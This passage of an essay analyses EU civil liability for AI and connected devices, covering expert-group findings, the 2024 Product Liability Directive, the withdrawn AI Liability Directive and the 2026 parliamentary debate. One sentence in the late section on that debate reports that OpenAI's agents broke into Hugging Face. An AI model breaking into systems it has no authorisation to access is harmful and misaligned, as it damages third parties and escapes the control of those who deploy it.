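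Bertolini and Episcopo agree that machines are objects, but they think legal personality could be useful for some of them, as it is for companies. The law could require a machine to have minimum capital, insurance and an entry in a public register, and its creators and operators could own shares in it. Victims would then have a single defendant instead of several. This is a reasonable solution, but a law could achieve the same result by naming one company and requiring it to buy insurance.

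### Proof and recorded data

The Commission had left open whether victims or defendants should carry the burden of proof. In finding 25, the formation kept the general rule that a victim must prove what caused her harm. Most of its other findings on proof are exceptions to this rule.

One exception concerns recorded data. Finding 20 would require producers to make a machine record how it operates if the information is typically essential for explaining accidents and recording it is proportionate. Cars would have to keep records, but an AI-equipped doll would not, because doing so would mean recording children's conversations. Under finding 22, if the data are missing or the defendant refuses reasonable access to them, the court would presume that the data would have proved the victim's point, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

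In the formation's example, two self-driving cars collide, although they normally use radio signals to set which goes first. The owner of one car refuses to disclose its data, so the court presumes that her car signalled the other to go first and then went anyway. If her car had never recorded the data, she would still have to compensate the victim but could recover the money from the producer (finding 23).

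A breach of safety rules would also shift the burden of proof (finding 24). Suppose a hacker enters a home network in a way typical of poorly secured devices, and the victim shows that her connected kettle did not meet a legal cybersecurity standard. The kettle's producer would then have to prove that the hacker got in through another device. The formation considered the reverse rule, under which compliance would create a presumption in the producer's favour. It decided against this because technology changes too fast and producers should respond to new threats sooner than lawmakers can.

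Finding 26 would let courts ease the proof of causation after weighing factors such as the likelihood that the technology contributed to the harm and how well anyone can reconstruct what it did. The formation gave the example of a delivery robot that injures a pedestrian for unknown reasons. The retailer may have failed to install an update, an employee may have overloaded the robot, a hacker may have taken control of it, or teenagers may have jumped on it. If the missing update and the overloading each had a 30% chance of being the cause, neither would be more likely than not to have caused the injury, but together they reach 60%, and the retailer is responsible for both. The formation suggested that a combined likelihood above a threshold such as 50% could help shift the burden to the retailer. Findings 15 and 27 would reverse the burden of proving a defect or fault where proof is disproportionately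 difficult or expensive.

Bertolini and Episcopo consider this reliance on rules of proof a basic mistake. A standard such as "disproportionate" difficulty is vague, and national courts would apply it differently. A victim excused from proving the defect might still have to prove causation. A producer could avoid the presumption about missing data by handing over the data, and the victim would then have to pay an engineer to interpret them. Proving a breach of safety rules could be just as expensive. Bertolini and Episcopo would rather presume both defect and causation from the start and let the producer or operator contest them.

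The formation anticipated part of this. It wanted defendants to disclose data in a readable format, and it included the difficulty of understanding the data among the factors in finding 26. But that factor only helps once a victim has gone to court. The formation argued for keeping the general rule on the grounds that fairness requires a balance between both sides and that more specific measures might interfere with national court procedure. Even so, someone with 2,000 euros of damage and a 5,000 euro expert's bill would still be unlikely to sue.

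### The smart home fire under finding 29

Finding 29 is the most useful recommendation for people with connected devices from several companies. It applies when companies cooperate, by contract or in a similar way, to supply parts of one "commercial and technological unit". If the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but not which part, every company that may have been responsible would be liable for the whole amount. To decide whether the parts form a unit, a court would consider joint marketing, how far the parts depend on each other technically, and whether they are made specifically for each other (finding 30).

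In the Commission's example, a house burned down because its smoke detector was silent. If the homeowner could prove that the detector, the thermostat or the application was defective, but not which one, his claim would probably fail against each company under the 1985 Directive. Under finding 29, he could claim the full cost of the house from any of the three companies if they had contracts to make their products work together and marketed them jointly. The neighbour could do the same, since finding 29 does not require the victim to have a contract with anyone.

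The homeowner would still have to rule out causes outside the unit, such as a failed internet connection. The internet provider would not normally belong to the unit, because smart devices work with any provider. The finding would also do little for someone who bought three unrelated devices and connected them himself, even though the cause is likely to be hardest to find in that case.

The formation tested its rule on a similar case, a smart alarm that fails to alert the police to a burglary. It argued that victims should not lose out because several companies now supply an alarm that used to come from a single manufacturer. Otherwise, a company might split its system into separate products to obscure who is responsible. The companies are also in the best position to prevent their products from interfering with each other and to agree in advance on how to divide the cost of accidents.

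### Data, redress and insurance

The Commission had asked which kinds of damage the law should compensate, and whether to set thresholds or caps. On most of this, the formation simply recommended the same treatment for comparable risks (finding 5). It gave a more detailed answer on lost or damaged data. Finding 32 would allow compensation where:

- a contract provides for it;
- the damage interferes with a property right, for example in the disk that holds the data;
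- the person responsible breaks a criminal law or another binding rule meant to prevent such damage;
- he intends to cause harm.

The formation did not want to treat data as property in general, because people constantly alter data that others control and a broad rule could make them liable for ordinary behaviour. Under its approach, a hacker who deletes someone's photos from a cloud service would be liable, and so would a neighbour who carelessly breaks the owner's computer where the photos are stored. If the neighbour carelessly damages the cloud company's servers instead, the owner of the photos may have no claim against him, because she does not own the servers.

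The Commission considered redress crucial because it determines who ultimately bears the cost. Under Finding 31, each company would generally owe only its own share at this stage, but companies that formed a commercial and technological unit would count as one debtor. Suppose an operator has paid a victim 100,000 euros and was responsible for 40% of the damage, while the hardware, software and cloud suppliers were responsible for the rest. The operator would normally have to establish each supplier's share and claim it separately. If the suppliers formed a unit, the operator could claim the whole 60,000 euros from any one of them.

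The formation was cautious about compulsory insurance, which the Commission had raised as a possibility. Under Finding 33, compulsory insurance is more suitable the more frequent or severe the harm, and the less likely the operator is to be able to pay. Insurers may refuse to cover a risk they cannot calculate, and a legal duty to insure would then keep the technology off the market. Under Finding 34, compensation funds would be used for victims who have a valid claim but cannot collect the money, for example because the machine is uninsured or nobody can identify it. The formation also suggested compensating people seriously injured by cybercrime in the same way as victims of violent crime.

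Bertolini and Episcopo want funds that pay without proof of fault to play a much larger role, especially where no insurance market exists. Taxes or private contributions would finance these funds. The formation saw no need for new kinds of funds if its liability rules worked properly. That seems optimistic, given its own warning that insurers might not cover new technologies.

### One law or many

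In its list of next steps, the Commission had asked whether any new legislation should apply to all sectors or be made sector by sector. Bertolini and Episcopo argue for sector-by-sector rules. They do not think that "AI and other emerging digital technologies" is a category that the law can regulate, because it includes vacuum cleaners, trading software and artificial limbs, which have no common technical feature and raise different concerns. European countries already have separate liability rules for doctors, drivers and financial intermediaries, and Bertolini and Episcopo see no reason to put these groups under one regime just because they have started using AI.

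The formation responded in finding 4 by ruling out "a single solution suitable for the entire spectrum of risks". Strict liability would apply to some machines, and for others the law could raise the standard of care, shift the burden of proof or extend the rules on human helpers. Bertolini and Episcopo acknowledge that the formation opposed a uniform solution and that the Commission had given it a very broad task, but they criticise it for dividing technologies only by level of risk instead of analysing them type by type.

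Finding 4 is a good answer to the criticism that the findings treat all technologies alike, but it doesn't resolve the uncertainty about who would be liable. The formation offered legislatures a range of options and mostly left them to decide which to apply to each technology. The operator of a small, slow robot mower in a public park could have read all 34 findings without learning whether he would be strictly liable if it cut someone's foot.

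## From advice to legislation, 2020 to December 2026

The Commission published its promised report on AI, the Internet of Things and robotics on 19 February 2020, together with a White Paper on AI. The *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concluded that existing laws could in principle deal with these technologies, but that the combination of complexity, autonomy and opacity might leave some victims without the compensation they deserved. It argued that people injured by AI should be no less protected than people injured by older technologies.

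The Commission turned much of the expert group's advice into questions for the public. It asked whether operators of machines that expose the public to serious risks, such as delivery robots, should be strictly liable and perhaps required to have insurance. For all other AI, it asked whether the law should make fault and causation easier to prove. The Commission also considered clarifying the 1985 Directive's definition of a product and its rule that a producer is liable only for defects present when he put the product into circulation. It warned that a victim who had not installed a safety update might receive less compensation because of contributory negligence.

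### Parliament's proposal and the KRONE ruling

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a draft regulation on the liability of AI operators and asked the Commission to propose it. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable unless they proved force majeure, and they would need insurance. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they proved that they were not at fault, for example because they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and kept it updated.

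Parliament's draft capped compensation at two million euros for death and injury, and at one million for property damage and certain economic losses. The caps applied to each operation of a system, however many people it hurt. If one accident injured three people who each lost a million euros, each would receive about 667,000. The expert group's findings did not require such low limits, and the Commission never proposed the regulation.

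On 10 June 2021, the Court of Justice ruled in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (C-65/20) on whether information can be a defective product. An Austrian newspaper, the Kronen Zeitung, had printed a health column that recommended putting grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her foot for about three hours, suffered a toxic reaction and sued the publisher. The Court held that the newspaper was not defective, because the advice had nothing to do with the newspaper as a physical object. The column was a service, which the 1985 Directive did not cover.

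On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to replace the 1985 Directive and another, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims under national law easier to prove. Parliament and the Council adopted the first on 23 October 2024.

### Software, services and information

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or the 2024 Directive, lists software and the digital files that control 3D printers as products (Article 4(1)). It excludes free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially (Article 2(2)). The German government's bill to implement the directive, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, treats AI systems as products, as well as software, however the supplier delivers it.

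Services in general are also still not covered, so the Besançon hospital would still not be liable as a producer. But a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions counts as a component (Article 4(3) and (4)). A car's navigation system, for example, may need live traffic data. If the manufacturer supplies or authorises the data feed, it is liable when wrong data make the car unsafe. This largely answers the Commission's 2018 question about companies that supply data.

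The recitals follow the KRONE ruling and exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. The Directive's text does not settle whether this exclusion covers a chatbot's answers. If a chatbot tells a user to keep horseradish on her foot for three hours, its provider can argue that the advice is only information. The user can reasonably reply that the software's function is to produce answers, unlike the newspaper in KRONE, which was printed paper carrying advice, so a tendency to produce dangerous answers is a flaw in the product itself.

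### Who is liable

In 2018 the Commission doubted whether the original manufacturer was still the right defendant once others could change a device. Article 8 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive keeps the manufacturer liable for what happens within its control, which includes updates it supplies, changes it authorises and its ability to supply updates (Article 4(5)). Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer.

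If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can now sue its authorised representative as well as the importer. If neither exists in the EU, the victim can sue the fulfilment company that stores and ships the goods. Distributors are still liable only as a last resort, and now have one month to name a responsible company in the EU or their own supplier. The same rule applies to an online marketplace only if it presents the sale in a way that leads consumers to think the marketplace, or a trader under its control, is the supplier.

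The legislators did not adopt the expert group's proposal for strict operator liability. The pedestrian hit by a delivery robot therefore still has no product liability claim against a delivery company that merely uses it. She has one if the company developed the robot for its own use, because Article 4(10)(c) then treats the company as a manufacturer.

### Defects that appear after sale

The basic test is still the safety that people are entitled to expect, but a product is now also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires (Article 7(1)). Courts must consider how any ability to learn affects the product. This doesn't make every unexpected action a defect, but the recitals come close by stating that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm.

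Courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements. The Commission's 2020 report described a children's smartwatch, flagged by Iceland, whose weak security let strangers track and contact the child wearing it. If someone used such a watch to find and injure a child, Article 13(1) would prevent the manufacturer from reducing its liability by blaming the attacker. A court may still reduce compensation if the victim was at fault, so the Commission's concern about users failing to install updates remains relevant.

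Courts used to ask what people could expect when the producer put the product into circulation. If the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, they now ask what people could expect when it gave up control. That moment is hard to identify for a connected thermostat whose maker has stopped issuing updates but could still send one. The maker arguably still has control under the wording of Article 4(5), and companies will surely contest this.

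### Damage

The 500 euro rule has gone, so the family whose greenhouse suffered 1,200 euros of damage from a falling drone would receive the full amount in every member state, and would also be paid if the damage were only 450 euros. Property used for work is excluded only if its owner uses it exclusively for work (Article 6). A self-employed florist who also drives her delivery van to the seaside could recover the 9,000 euros of damage to it, but a florist's company could not, because only natural persons can claim.

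Article 6 also adds medically recognised psychological harm and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. Someone who loses family photos to a program like WannaCry could therefore have a claim, but a business that loses customer files could not. The Bulgarian owner of the broken hard disk would now be claiming for a recognised kind of damage, but would still have to prove what had been on the disk.

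Purely economic loss is still not covered, nor are invasions of privacy or discrimination that cause none of the listed kinds of damage. This matters for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as payments on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, and notes that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the client.

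### The defences that survive

A producer can still argue that the defect probably arose after he put the product on the market. But he cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a related service or a substantial modification within his control, or from his failure to supply an update needed for safety (Article 11(2)). The legislators largely followed the expert group on this point.

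They rejected its advice to abolish the development risk defence. To use the defence under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer must now show that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product was marketed or while it was still under the manufacturer's control. If researchers find a flaw in a robot's software in its third year, while the manufacturer is still issuing updates, the defence should fail for an accident in the fourth. Member states may keep existing exceptions to the defence, or create new ones for particular categories of product if the public interest justifies them (Article 18).

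Compliance with the law remains a defence if it caused the defect. Victims still lose their rights after ten years, but the limit is now 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek redress from that company (Article 12(2)), though the victim can still sue either of them.

### Proof

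The victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link (Article 10(1)). But once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and, if the effort is proportionate, to present it in a form that is easy to understand (Article 9). This partly answers Bertolini and Episcopo's objection that victims would have to pay an engineer to interpret raw data.

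The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the defect is established, the court presumes causation if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. In complex cases, if the victim still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect, the causal link or both despite disclosure, Article 10(4) requires her to show only that what she cannot prove is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

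The 2024 Directive omits the expert group's proposed duty to make machines record how they operate. Its disclosure rule covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company whose robot kept no records has none to disclose. Other laws may require records. For example, the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI by level of risk, requires high-risk systems to keep logs. Where no other law requires records, the Directive gives manufacturers little reason to collect evidence that could be used against them.

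### The smart home fire under the new rules

Suppose the smoke detector, thermostat and energy-saving application all reach the market after the new rules take effect. The homeowner can sue the application's maker as a manufacturer, which was doubtful in 2018. If he shows that the detector was installed and stayed silent during the fire, he probably has a plausible claim, and the court can order the companies to hand over their logs.

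If it is clear from the logs that the application switched off the detector, the case against the application is strong, because nobody expects an energy-saving program to disable a fire alarm. The detector's manufacturer would reply that the device had carried out a valid command. That argument is weaker than it was, because the court must now consider the foreseeable effect of connected products and, for a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", any failure to prevent it (Article 7(2)). If both products were defective and contributed to the loss, the homeowner can claim the full value of the house from either company.

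A company that withheld its log would face a presumption that its product was defective. It could still try to prove that the fire had spread too fast for an alarm to make a difference.

The case is difficult when everybody cooperates but the logs are inconclusive. Suppose an expert puts the chance that the detector was at fault at 40%, the application at 40% and the internet connection at 20%. If "likely" in Article 10(4) means more likely than not, the homeowner's claim against each company fails when considered separately. Under the expert group's finding 29, both companies would have been liable if their products formed a commercial and technological unit. The European Union's legislators did not adopt that rule, but another provision may produce a similar result. If the detector's manufacturer authorised the connection, the application counts as a component within the manufacturer's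 control, and the manufacturer is liable for defects in either product. The homeowner can then arguably add the two probabilities together, for an 80% chance that the manufacturer is liable.

But according to the recitals, a manufacturer does not authorise a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending a brand. The 40% figure would therefore apply again to a homeowner who linked the devices on his own initiative.

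The neighbour has the same claims against the manufacturers and needs no contract with them. Her claim against the homeowner still depends only on national law, and in most countries she must prove that he was careless.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The proposed AI Liability Directive concerned fault-based claims for damage caused by AI systems. The victim must show that the defendant breached a duty of care, that the breach affected what the AI system did, and that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. The victim has little chance of proving the second point if nobody can explain how the system reached its output. Article 4 would have required courts to presume that point if the victim proved the other two and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.

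A job applicant whom an AI screening tool rejects because of her ethnic origin has no injury, damaged property or lost data, so the 2024 Directive does not help her. The proposal would have let a court order the provider or the employer to disclose evidence, because the AI Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk. If the evidence showed that the provider had trained the tool on data that breached the AI Act's quality rules, the court would have presumed that the bad data led to the rejection unless the provider proved otherwise. The applicant would still have needed a national law that compensates such harm, because the proposal created no new right to damages.

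The disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems. For other AI, the presumption applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. It applied against private users only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so. The smart home neighbour would have gained almost nothing from these rules. The Commission postponed a decision on strict liability for operators to a review five years after the directive was due to take effect in national law.

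### The withdrawal and the 2026 debate

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and withdrew it later that year. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the decision in Parliament on 22 October 2026. He said that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance" in the Council, where national governments sit (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Both explanations may be true, since a Commission that wants fewer rules has little reason to push for one that governments don't want.

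In the debate, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Her comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the 2024 Directive already treats software much like the charger. The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued more convincingly that fines under that Act punish companies without compensating victims, who still have trouble proving fault and causation.

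The centre-right Swedish member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had taken a similar position on autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin that month, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The cost to developers matters, but the AI Act is not a substitute for liability law, because it is designed to prevent harm and contains few rules on who pays when harm occurs. Parts of the Act are also not yet in force, as Stanciuc notes.

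In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. A company in Hugging Face's position cannot seek compensation under the 2024 Directive, which allows only natural persons to claim. The withdrawn 2022 proposal covered businesses as victims, but it relied heavily on duties in the AI Act, which mostly does not apply to systems before they reach the market. Reviving it unchanged would therefore not give van Sparrentak the coverage of testing and development she wants.

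Andrea Bertolini's 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, also favours new legislation over a return to the old text. He argues for strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator for the victim to sue, and warns that national rules will diverge without EU legislation. He and Episcopo wanted something similar in 2021. Strict liability would help the pedestrian hit by a robot more than a presumption about fault would, but it also seems to be the option least likely to win support from governments reluctant to accept the milder directive.

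### Which states are ready, and which products are covered

Member states must apply the 2024 Directive from 9 December 2026. Only Hungary had finished transposing it by 24 June, according to *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Thirteen states, including France, Spain, Belgium and Poland, had taken no meaningful public steps.

Germany has since completed its law. The Bundestag passed it on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls it the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. Austria is late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and consultation closed on 12 November, but on 4 December Januschewsky found no government bill on parliament's website.

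A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so until Austria passes its law, someone injured there by a new app would have to rely on the old Austrian statute. The courts must interpret that statute in line with the Directive as far as the statute's wording allows. The injured person might also be able to claim against the state for missing the deadline.

Even states that act on time may have different rules. Article 3 forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than the Directive, unless the Directive allows them. Yet Faegre Drinker found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts dropped the word "excessive" from the test in Article 10(4), so a Finnish victim would need to show only difficulties, not excessive ones. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether this is allowed. Differences over the development risk defence are easier to justify. Finland's draft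 excludes the defence, while Germany's bill kept it except for genetically engineered products.

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text applied them only after 9 December and kept the 1985 rules only for products marketed before that day, so neither law would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

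Which rules apply depends on when someone first supplies the individual item for distribution or use in the EU. A thermostat that its European manufacturer delivered to a wholesaler in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if a customer buys it the following spring, while an identical one delivered in January 2027 comes under the new rules. The position is less clear for apps, because the recitals suggest treating a substantially modified version as newly marketed but Article 2 contains no such rule. The maker of an app from 2024 and a user injured by its 2027 version could therefore each argue for a different law.
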